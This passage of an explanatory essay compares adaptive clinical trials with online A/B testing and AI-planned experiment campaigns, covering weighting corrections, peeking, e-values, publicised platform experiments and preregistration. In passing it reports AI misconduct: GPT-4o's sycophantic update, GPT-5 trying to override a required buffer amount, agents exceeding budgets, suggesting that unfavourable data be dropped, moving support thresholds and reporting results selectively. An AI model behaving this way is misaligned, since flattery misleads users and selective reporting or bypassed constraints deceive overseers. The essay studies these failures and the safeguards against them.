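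Trella and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had learned anything. A separate engineering fault had ruined the data of seven patients, so they built a simulator from the other 72. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in a particular situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. The comparison suggested that the algorithm had correctly learned to send prompts in the evening to people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. In a similar morning situation, an equally encouraging trend was probably due to chance. This analysis shows that the algorithm learned some real patterns, but not that patients brushed better than they would have without it.

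A badly timed phone prompt does much less harm than a wrong dose, so Oralytics is a lenient test. Its algorithm was also part of the treatment, whereas the networks discussed above would be part of the trial's design. The team saved larger changes for a second trial. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes this kind of cycle, in which developers learn during one deployment, analyze the data afterwards and redesign the system.

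### Certifying the rule or protecting the conclusion

A regulator could approve a frozen network because it performed well in simulation. The alternative is to let any network make the choices and analyze the trial with a method that doesn't depend on how good those choices are. The analysis can use the recorded probability of each assignment, or a combination test with stage weights fixed in the protocol.

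| | Frozen rule tested by simulation | Any rule, recorded odds | Any rule, fixed stage weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | Controlled in the scenarios covered | Controlled approximately, in large trials with moderate odds | Controlled if each stage's own test is valid |
| Trend in outcomes | Covered only if simulated | Does not bias the comparison | Does not bias it if the odds are constant within each stage |
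| Changing the rule midway | Requires new simulations | Allowed | Allowed between stages |
| Power | Estimated in advance | No guarantee | No guarantee |

An analysis can use the recorded odds to weight each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of the assignment that the patient received. In the earlier example, a useless treatment seemed to raise the response rate from 35.7% to 42.3% because more of its patients joined after care had improved. In the first period the odds were even, so every response counts twice, and each arm has 15 × 2 = 30. In the second period, the 40 responses on the new treatment count 1.25 times each and the 10 in the control arm count five times each, which gives 50 for each arm. Both weighted totals are 80 for 200 patients, or 40%, so the false difference disappears.

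This correction is valid for any network that uses only past data to set the odds. But uneven odds yield less information, so 100 patients split 99 to 1 provide only about as much as four split evenly. The Oralytics team kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1 for this reason. Even with an unbiased estimate, the p-value can be inaccurate, because the usual bell-curve approximation can fail if the odds swing widely during the trial.

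The recorded odds also have to be correct. If the software logs odds of 50% but uses 80%, the weights will introduce a bias. Simulation has an advantage because it runs the design's actual code. Yang and colleagues point out that their guarantee would still hold if the code that analyzes the data contained an undiscovered error. The Oralytics team saved the odds, the random seeds and each version of the algorithm so that others could reconstruct the algorithm's decisions. Falling back to 50% also kept the odds known when the normal procedure failed.

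Simulating a frozen network is practical for a few scenarios. At 24 microseconds per decision, a network assigning 1,030 patients per trial could complete 100,000 simulated trials in about 41 minutes. The 960 billion trials that Yang and colleagues needed, with 800 patients each, would take more than 500 years at that speed on a single processor, though many processors could share the work. Certifying a network that retrains itself during the trial would take far longer. If each simulated trial included one minute of retraining, 100,000 trials would take ten weeks for a single scenario.

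The E20 draft leans towards protecting the trial's conclusion, since it urges caution about simulated error rates and suggests fixed weights for response-adaptive randomization. Those weights keep the statistical test valid, but a bad network could still assign most patients to the worse treatment or leave the trial with little power. A sponsor would therefore need simulations to show that its network was worth using.

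Limits on what the network may do can protect patients and statistical power even if the simulations are wrong. Suppose a network may choose any ratio from 20:80 to 80:20 for the second half of the invented trial, with equal weights for the two halves and no early stopping. If the drug is as good as hoped, power can't fall below 83%, the figure in the earlier 80:20 example, however badly the network was trained. The limits also cap the benefit at about 15 extra recoveries, as in that example.

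## How do online platforms run sequential experiments without an outside regulator?

A company that wants software to divide visitors between two versions of a web page can usually start the same day, whereas the sponsor of the invented trial would have to justify its neural network to a regulator. The company chooses which outcome to measure, watches the results arrive and decides when to stop. In most cases it doesn't have to register the experiment, submit it for outside review or publish the result.

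Engineers call a randomized experiment on an online platform an *A/B test*. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 a year. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) reports that some organizations run tens of thousands at once. A visitor to Bing, Google or LinkedIn takes part in tens of experiments at the same time. If each user could join only one, each experiment would have too few users to detect small effects. Small effects matter because, on a site that earns billions of dollars, missing a 0.5% fall in revenue costs tens of millions.

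Software does much of the monitoring. A test starts with a small share of users, and the software produces a new scorecard about every 15 minutes. If an important measure gets much worse, the software stops the test automatically. Otherwise it adds more users, and the final result usually rests on one or two weeks of data. The software also checks the randomization. In one example, a test meant to split users evenly put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million tests, so the software marks the result invalid.

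Some testing platforms also offer bandit rules, which trialists have hardly used. Clicks arrive within seconds, so the next assignment can use them, and there is no doctor who could guess the assignment and hold a patient back.

### The laws that do apply

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires ethics boards to review research on people, mainly when a federal agency conducts or pays for it. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that pays for a test of its own checkout page is outside the rule, both because no federal agency is involved and because the test isn't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't approve experiments in advance.

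European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, but a company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. It must tell users how it uses their data and assess high-risk uses beforehand. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. The auditors examine the platform as a whole, and nobody outside the company has to approve each experiment.

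### Stopping at a good moment

Experimenters are much more tempted to stop a trial at the first significant result when a dashboard shows them the latest figures all day. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh calculated in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that stopping this way, known as peeking, can more than double the false-positive rate in a test with 10,000 observations.

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for peeking in 2,101 experiments run in 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. Customers could watch their results and stop at any time, and by default the dashboard labeled a version a "winner" at the equivalent of 90% confidence in a two-sided test. Results just below and just above that threshold provide almost the same evidence, so a sudden jump in stopping there would show that people were reacting to the threshold.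 Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of experimenters with results near the threshold reacted to it. Among those experimenters, peeking raised the share of significant results that were false from 33% to 42%. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), another version of the paper, reports that 73% stopped at the threshold and that the false share rose from 33% to 40%, so the estimates depend on the analysis.

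Peeking may not be universal. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no sign of it in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform, and its simulations suggest the methods would have detected even a modest amount. Firms may have learned from earlier mistakes, or they may have little reason to mislead themselves when they are spending their own money. Berman and colleagues point out that an advertising agency testing its own campaign for a client has a different incentive.

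Even without peeking, a third of the significant results in the Optimizely data would have been false, because about 73% of the changes had no effect. Out of 1,000 tests, 730 would be of changes with no effect, and a 10% false positive rate would make 73 of them look significant. If the tests also detected 148 of the 270 real effects, there would be 221 significant results, 73 of them false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* found the same problem in a larger sample, where between 18% and 25% of significant results were false at the stricter 5% level.

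Large companies deal with this by repeating experiments. According to Kohavi and colleagues, search teams rerun every positive result, and only the second run counts towards the team's record. In the example, about 4 of the 73 useless changes would pass again in the same direction. With the same power as before, about 81 of the 148 real effects would pass, so only about one in 20 of the surviving results would be false. The companies would lose many real improvements, but the second run gives an unbiased estimate of each effect. Repeating tests is easier for a website, which can find another million users in a week, than for drug companies, few of which could afford to repeat every successful trial.

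### A test that stays valid at any moment

Johari and colleagues argue that experimenters are right to want to act on data as it arrives, and that statistical methods should let them. Their test keeps a running score that is never negative and, if the change being tested has no effect, has an expected value of at most 1. In that case, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result that *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents as Ville's inequality. To limit the risk of a false positive to 5%, the experimenter can therefore check the score continually and stop when it reaches 20.

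The reason is the same as in gambling. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If her chance were higher, she could stop at $20 and finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in fair games.

The simplest score of this kind is a likelihood ratio, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains. Suppose a shop divides its visitors evenly between an old page and a new one, and counts only those who click. If the pages are equally good, each click is equally likely to come from either page. The shop hopes that the new page will raise the click rate from 4% to 6%, in which case 60% of the clicks would come from it. Each click then changes the score as follows:

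- new page: multiply by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2
- old page: multiply by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

If the pages are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. After 100 clicks, 60 of them on the new page, the score is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5, and the shop has to continue. After 150 clicks, 90 of them on the new page, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5, and the shop can stop. In an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 150 clicks, 86 on the new page would have been enough.

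Being able to stop at any time also increases the maximum sample. An ordinary test needs about 155 clicks for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, while the any-time test may need up to about 220, roughly 40% more. The any-time test stops after about 130 clicks on average if the new page is as good as hoped, but nearly always runs to the maximum if the pages are equally good.

The score also depends on the shop's guess about the improvement. If the new page's true share of clicks is only 52%, the score tends to shrink, and the shop may never detect the difference. Johari and colleagues therefore average the likelihood ratios for many possible effects, and the average is still a fair bet. They used data from more than 40,000 past experiments to compare this any-time test with ordinary tests. When the ordinary test's planners had guessed the effect exactly, the any-time test sometimes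 finished sooner but could also need two to three times as many users. When the guess was wrong by 30% or 50%, the any-time test was typically much shorter. Two of the three authors had worked at Optimizely and the third advised it, so the company had an interest in a favorable comparison.

Experimenters can often reach a result sooner if they give up some flexibility. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that anyone who commits to a maximum sample size can use a threshold below 1/α. In the shop's test, with a maximum of 220 clicks, the threshold could fall from 20 to about 16. Companies can also borrow group sequential designs from medicine. *Let Them Peek* (2026) found that these designs shortened experiments by 43.1% on average on realistic data.

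Bandit rules need more care because the odds of assignment change during the test. If the shop sends 80% of visitors to the new page, that page should receive 80% of the clicks even if it is no better, so the multipliers have to change to about 1.07 and 0.71. The average is again 1, and the guarantee holds for any bandit that sets its odds from past data alone. The method that Johari and colleagues used for equal groups is harder to extend to bandits. They proved that it works if the average click rate is known, but could not say how much the error rate would rise if the software had to estimate it.

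These methods are in commercial use. Optimizely introduced sequential tests in 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar service from Adobe. No regulator required either company to offer these tests. Customers who acted on false results had a reason to want better software, and the companies competed to sell it to them.

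### A valid test of the wrong outcome

Most platforms care whether people will still be using the product in six months, but have to decide within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last three days to three months. The participants thought effects seldom change direction later. In a set of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

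The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook once weakened the filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Even with perfect error control, a two-week test would have supported removing the filters.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and trusted the users' response. The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged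 impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. If people reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and testing. Clinical trial designers would face a similar problem if they trained a network to improve one symptom and then judged the drug by that symptom alone.

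OpenAI's testers had raised doubts, but the company followed the metric. ICH wants a trial's committee to be able to depart from an efficacy rule over doubts of this kind. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behavior even when the A/B results are good, but the company itself decides whether a concern is serious enough.

### Three experiments that became public

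For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive or negative words from the news feeds of about 689,000 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was tiny, but many users were angry that the company had tried to alter their mood without telling them.

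For consent, Facebook relied on the data policy that everyone accepts when joining. Two of the study's authors had worked on it at Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself, so no ethics board examined it. The journal then published an expression of concern about consent, while accepting that the Common Rule did not bind a private company. In October 2014 Facebook announced closer review of research on sensitive subjects such as emotions, by a panel of its own researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff. The panel could stop a bad experiment, but its members had a conflict of interest because their employer wanted the results.

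Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn ran experiments on more than 20 million members, varying whether its "People You May Know" feature recommended more close contacts or more distant ones. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) found that moderately distant contacts helped people change jobs the most. The result was valuable to social science, but it also means that some versions of the feature gave members worse job prospects than other versions did. LinkedIn said that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy. In a medical trial with an outcome that important, an outside committee would normally have monitored whether one group was doing worse.

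The third experiment ran on Reddit without the company's knowledge. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on a forum where people invite others to change their views. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments over several months. The bots posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. iAfrica reported that the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

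Here a university ethics committee did look at the plan beforehand. The university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not legally binding. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and defended this by the importance of the topic. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, but most of the pressure on them came after the forum's users had been deceived.

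### How far the companies' defense goes

A company could reply that these cases are exceptional. Most A/B tests compare colors, layouts or loading speeds, and an ethics board reading 20,000 proposals a year would either delay them all or stop reading carefully. Kohavi and colleagues add that about two-thirds of promising ideas fail to improve their target measure. Without experiments, companies would release many of those ideas to everyone. If Facebook had changed its news feed for all users without a control group, the change would have needed no more permission than the experiment did, and nobody would have learned how it affected people's moods.

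This is a good argument against treating every A/B test like a drug trial. It is weaker for tests designed to affect someone's mood or job prospects, which are rare enough for a board to review. A company could sort its experiments by risk, as Facebook said it would, and send only the risky ones for outside review.

The commercial argument has a similar limit. A company that wrongly concludes that a new checkout page works will lose sales, so it has a reason to control its false-positive rate. It has much less reason to look for harm that doesn't reduce revenue or use, such as a LinkedIn member missing a job. OpenAI reversed its update within days, but it could see the problem because users complained in public. LinkedIn members who get worse job recommendations have no reason to complain, because they can't see what other members were shown.

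Publication can reveal faults that a company has missed. *The Upworthy Research Archive* describes a collection of 32,487 headline experiments, whose records the news site Upworthy let academics publish. Three years after the archive was published, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that the randomization had probably failed for part of 2013 and early 2014, which may have affected 7,004 experiments, or 22% of the total. Upworthy's editors had been using those tests to choose headlines. Modern platforms automatically check for uneven groups and might have caught the fault sooner, but outsiders usually have to take the companies' word that the checks work.

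Users have even less influence than outside researchers. They can rarely find out which experiments they are in, and leaving one usually means giving up the service. OpenAI has said it plans to try some updates first on volunteers. They would have a choice, but they may react differently from other users, so the company would probably still want a randomized test on people who hadn't volunteered.

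## What could a plan fixed in advance look like for experiments chosen by AI?

Over six months, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed 29,527 different chemical mixtures, and robots in a Boston laboratory made and tested them. GPT-5 received the results of each round before it designed the next, similar to the use of interim results in an adaptive trial. People fixed some parts of this campaign in advance and changed others along the way. Adaptive trial practice suggests which parts a laboratory should write down before the first reaction.

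### Campaigns that AI already plans

The laboratory belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI announced the work in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). In cell-free synthesis, chemists make a protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5's objective was to minimize the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein.

As Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, software checked every design before the robots ran it. Each plate had to hold four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls, and could use only listed ingredients in permitted volumes. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the team then added a check to prevent this. In the other, a unit-conversion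 error left every well with only glucose and ribose.

Much else changed during the campaign. After the second round, the team began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for. After the third, it switched to a new DNA template and a better cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and a paper describing the best existing recipe. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because so many were made at once. Lilly's sepsis trial had the same problem after the company changed which patients it enrolled and its manufacturing process at the same time.

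The team retested leading mixtures in larger wells and in tubes. The cheapest made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. The $698 came from another group's paper, not from a test alongside the new mixtures. The published figures imply that a liter of the new mixture cost about $1,280 instead of $1,676, and that roughly four-fifths of this saving came from using less cell extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure already specified those lower amounts. The new mixture also made 27% more protein per liter, but it used a different extract as well, so it is unclear how much GPT-5 contributed. Testing the published recipe with the same extract on the same plates would have provided a concurrent control.

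AI agents also run sequences of experiments in machine learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using the model Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. They fixed the question, a five-day deadline and a $3,000 budget for using the model. Each agent also had to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI process judged that it had explored enough. The researchers recorded every human intervention, including a one-day extension, and asked the original papers' authors to grade the agents' papers. The graders rejected both, and one thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices." The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion.

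But the agents often broke the rules. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit. In a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. But it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one at scale.

Ginkgo's limits held better, probably because software enforced them, whereas Kirgis and colleagues had put most of theirs in the agents' instructions. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) makes the same distinction. Limits worked wherever the agent's output passed through code the company controlled. Elsewhere, the agent sometimes helped people who wanted a positive result, for example by suggesting that they drop data from unfavorable days. The company now audits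 completed sessions for such requests.

Another approach is to build a system without goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one to help human researchers, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Such a system could suggest experiments and leave people to decide which to run. That would remove the risk of a planner working around its limits to reach a goal. But people would still report false positives if they tested hundreds of useless suggestions and reported only the ones that seemed to work.

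### A plan for 2,000 reactions

The table shows an invented plan for a hypothetical laboratory looking for additives that raise the yield of a chemical reaction. The laboratory has materials for 2,000 reactions, and an AI planner will choose which additives to test in each batch. The plan's parts come from clinical trials, and the benefits in the last column are inferences from what those parts do in trials.

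| Part of the plan | What the laboratory fixes | Trial practice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted experiments | A list of 600 additives, maximum amounts and forbidden combinations | The list of doses or groups that a committee may select | Review before action |
| Objective | Yield after two hours, always measured in the same way | Primary endpoint | Trustworthy conclusions |
| Budget | 1,500 reactions for screening and 500 for confirmation | Maximum sample size | Review before action |
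| Batch size | 42 additives with three reactions each, plus 24 controls, in random positions | Randomization with concurrent controls | Trustworthy conclusions |
| Planner | One saved version of the model, its instructions and its tools | Pre-specified adaptation rule | Visible departures |
| Review points | Before the first batch and after the fifth | Protocol review and interim analysis | Review before action |
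| Stopping rules | End screening at 35 hits; reviewers may end it if there are fewer than eight after five batches | Stopping thresholds, including a non-binding one | Visible departures |
| Access to results | The planner and two outside reviewers see screening results; nobody sees confirmation results until all are in | Independent committee and access log | Trustworthy conclusions |
| Departures | A dated log that nobody can edit, with the reason for each change and what its author had seen | List of protocol amendments | Visible departures |
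| Confirmation | New reactions, fresh materials, coded samples and a fixed test | Confirmatory trial | Trustworthy conclusions |

An additive passes the screen as a "hit" if its average yield beats that of the controls in its batch by a margin that an additive with no effect would reach only 2.5% of the time. If the yields of identical reactions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that margin is about 6 points. An additive that truly raises the yield by 10 points will pass about 90% of the time.

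Suppose the planner tests 420 additives over ten batches, of which 400 are useless and 20 add 10 points. The screen should find about 18 of the good ones. It should also produce

400 × 0.025 = 10

false hits, which will appear to add about 7 points on average. More than a third of the hits would therefore be false, even though nobody had broken a rule.

All 28 hits then go to confirmation, where each gets 12 new reactions. With a false-positive limit of 2.5% again, the average number of false hits that survive is

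10 × 0.025 = 0.25

and nearly all of the 18 good additives pass. An average of 0.25 still means that about one campaign in five would recommend at least one useless additive. With 12 reactions per additive, the laboratory could afford a stricter limit. At 0.25%, only 0.025 false hits would survive on average, and the test would still hardly ever miss an additive that adds 10 points.

The planner can choose additives for any reason without changing these figures, just as a committee can resize a trial under a combination test. But the planner may screen each additive only once, because five screenings would raise a useless additive's chance of passing at least once from 2.5% to about 12%.

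Confirmation also has to use new reactions, because including the screening results would carry over any luck that helped make an additive a hit. The materials should be fresh too, because a contaminated bottle could produce the same false result twice. Reserving 500 reactions for confirmation from the start keeps the planner from using every reaction on the search, as GPT-5.6 Sol nearly did.

The search would normally end early if fewer than eight of the 210 additives tested in the first five batches were hits. If all 210 were useless, about five would pass by chance, whereas about 14 would pass with the assumed mix. A count below eight would therefore suggest that the search is going badly, and stopping would save 750 reactions. The rule is non-binding, so the reviewers can still continue, for instance if a faulty instrument ruined two batches.

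The log should cover accidents as well as decisions. Ginkgo's plates normally incubated for 20 hours, but some incubated for up to 30 at busy times, and others for only six hours with shaking. Anyone comparing mixtures needs to know which plates those were. The plan also needs a procedure for new ingredients, since GPT-5 suggested more than 20. As in platform trials, the reviewers could approve each addition before anyone uses it, and it would then go through the same tests as the rest.

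### Fixing the planner or fixing the test

The laboratory could fix both the planner's rule and the test in advance, or fix only the test and the limits on what the planner may do. Certifying a fixed planner by simulation, as regulators do for some complicated trial designs, would be hard. The laboratory would need to run a large language model through thousands of simulated campaigns. It would also need to simulate the chemistry realistically, which it probably can't do if it needs to run the experiments at all.

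A system called Popper uses the other approach. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how one AI agent designs a test of a hypothesis and another carries it out and reports a p-value. The agents choose freely what to test next, but a fixed formula converts each p-value into a score:

e = ½ ÷ √p

The software multiplies the scores, as in the running scores for A/B tests, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. In one example, the agents tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test had a p-value of 1, so the product started at 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. After one failed attempt and a test with a p-value of 0.00047, the product was 30.8, and Popper accepted the hypothesis.

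The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, there must be no real effect for any of the tests to find. Second, the agents must choose each test without having seen its data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on data already used. The second condition is easy to meet in a laboratory, where the data don't exist until the robots run the reaction. The first depends on the agents' scientific judgment. If ZAP70 levels rise and fall with the immune signal because a third gene controls both, a test can give a tiny p-value even though ZAP70 regulates nothing. Popper uses another language model to check that each test is relevant, but no formula can guarantee that the check is right.

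If a formula fixed in advance determines the final verdict, an AI agent also cannot change which results count as support for a hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two coding agents to prefer results that supported a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent moved the threshold for support and reached a different verdict.

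If a laboratory claims only that an additive works, it doesn't need to keep the AI planner unchanged. It could replace the AI halfway through, and the confirmation test would be just as valid. But if it claims that a particular AI is good at finding additives, that AI is the treatment under test. The laboratory would then have to keep the AI unchanged and compare it with another method, such as choosing additives at random, under the same budget. OpenAI and Ginkgo's work supports the claim about their mixtures better than any claim about how much GPT-5 contributed to them.

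Saving the planner's exact version is useful in either case, because it lets others rerun it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying an agent to detect whether it reported results selectively, and then correcting the p-value. In its tests, leading agents refused to select results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. An agent's good behavior in a pilot is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in the real campaign. Replaying works for data analysis, which is easy to repeat, but a laboratory can't easily repeat 2,000 reactions.

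### Device changes that FDA approves in advance

The closest existing legal arrangement covers medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for each significant change to such a device, but with a *predetermined change control plan*, FDA can authorize future changes as part of the original marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

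Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and the likely effects of those changes. A hypothetical plan for a program that finds broken bones in X-rays might say that the company will retrain the program each year on images from new hospitals, test it on a separate set of 5,000 images, and release the new version only if it finds at least as many fractures as the old one without more false alarms. FDA would review that procedure once, before anyone knew how the retrained versions would perform.

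The imaginary laboratory could treat updates to its planner the same way. Its plan might allow a newer model to replace the current one between batches if 50 of the new model's draft designs pass the software's checks and the reviewers find no unsafe mixtures among them. This would be useful in a campaign of many months, because AI companies regularly replace their models.

Repeated attempts can allow a bad update to pass the test, much as repeated looks at a trial's data can produce a false positive. If an inferior version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries ten inferior versions has about a 40% chance of releasing one. A limit on the number of attempts, a stricter test, or new test images each time would reduce that risk.

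A change control plan also covers less than a campaign needs. The X-ray program's plan deals with changes to the program, which does the same job after each update. In a campaign, the planner's choices change even when the planner isn't updated, so the laboratory also needs limits on the experiments. FDA has legal power over devices, but most laboratories testing additives have no regulator to approve their plan and would have to find outside reviewers willing to do it.

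### Who has proposed something similar

Several groups have proposed parts of such a plan for research by AI. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents a log built for an agent that investigates crystal structures with computer models. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true, and can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The software lets the agent call a hypothesis supported if its probability is 80% or more, and refuted if it is 20% or less. Every entry is kept permanently. In one run, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and resolved or shelved them all.

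An outsider can follow this agent's reasoning much more easily than an ordinary agent's. But the agent sets the probabilities itself, so the 80% threshold doesn't limit false positives as a statistical test would. Takahara and Mizoguchi also note that evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started above 70%. Either the agent gave high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it didn't test those it rated highly rigorously enough. A separate confirmation stage would help show which explanation is right.

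*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) divides the work among several agents. A planner specifies in advance which files each step may use and change, how many repairs are allowed, and what counts as finished. One agent does the work, and another judges that work from evidence of what ran rather than from a summary. This division resembles the separation between a trial's sponsor and its monitoring committee, although the agents may miss the same errors if the same model runs them all.

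Access to the log makes faults in the work much easier to detect. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research and write papers without human help. Both tended to choose which experiments to report by their scores on the final test data, which makes the results look better than they are. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected such faults with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy was 74%. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code. The auditor would still be wrong about a quarter of the time, so the logs can't replace a confirmation stage.

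Others want researchers to register their plans publicly. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for mandatory preregistration in AI research, which the field's conferences and journals do not require. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument for studies whose subjects are AI agents, because it is very easy to try another version of such an experiment. *Introducing Science Superpowers* describes a free method from the company K-Dense that has research agents register their hypotheses before analyzing data, but the company's own description isn't evidence that the method works.

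Registration is also weaker when experiments are quick to run. An agent could try 50 versions of an analysis in an hour, pick one that gives the desired result, and then register it as a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem for studies that use a language model to classify data. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for choosing the model, then runs the final analysis with the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model wasn't available at registration, the researcher can't have tuned the procedure to it.

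In one test by Thomas and colleagues, models had to identify AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. Some instructions made a model wrongly label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In about 74% of these cases, the same instructions did not reach that rate with the next model. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven setups across their two tasks had produced a false result on the previous model, and only one did so on the next.

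Their method deliberately changes the model because the model in their studies produces the measurements, so a result that appears with only one version is suspect. The plan for 2,000 reactions can save one version because its planner only chooses what to test, and a laboratory instrument measures the yield. The confirmation reactions serve the same purpose as the unreleased model, because nobody can see the results before the laboratory runs the reactions.

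## Where does the comparison with clinical trials fail?

A trial committee choosing between two doses can't invent a third, whereas GPT-5 generated requests for more than 20 new ingredients during its campaign. AI-planned campaigns also differ from adaptive trials in several other ways, some much more important than others.

### Experiments that nobody listed

A laboratory can partly meet this objection by copying platform trials' rules for admitting new treatments. The difference in pace is harder to address. RECOVERY assessed 14 treatments in adults in just under two years, and people reviewed each one, while the planner in the invented plan picks 42 additives for a single batch.

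A laboratory can also list permitted actions instead of permitted experiments. *PUDA* (2026) describes software in which an AI agent builds a protocol from named commands, and human-reviewed code carries out each one. The agent chooses the commands and their settings but can't rewrite the code that drives the hardware. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adds a check on the whole protocol. Software first runs the protocol in a simulated copy of the laboratory and rejects it if it would overfill a container, cause a collision or mix chemicals that react dangerously.

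Such limits work even for unforeseen experiments, as long as somebody foresaw the hazard. Tables of incompatible chemicals usually cover pairs. The 600 additives in the invented plan form 179,700 pairs, which chemists could sort by chemical type. If the planner could combine additives freely, it could also choose from nearly 36 million groups of three, and three chemicals can be dangerous together even if every pair is safe.

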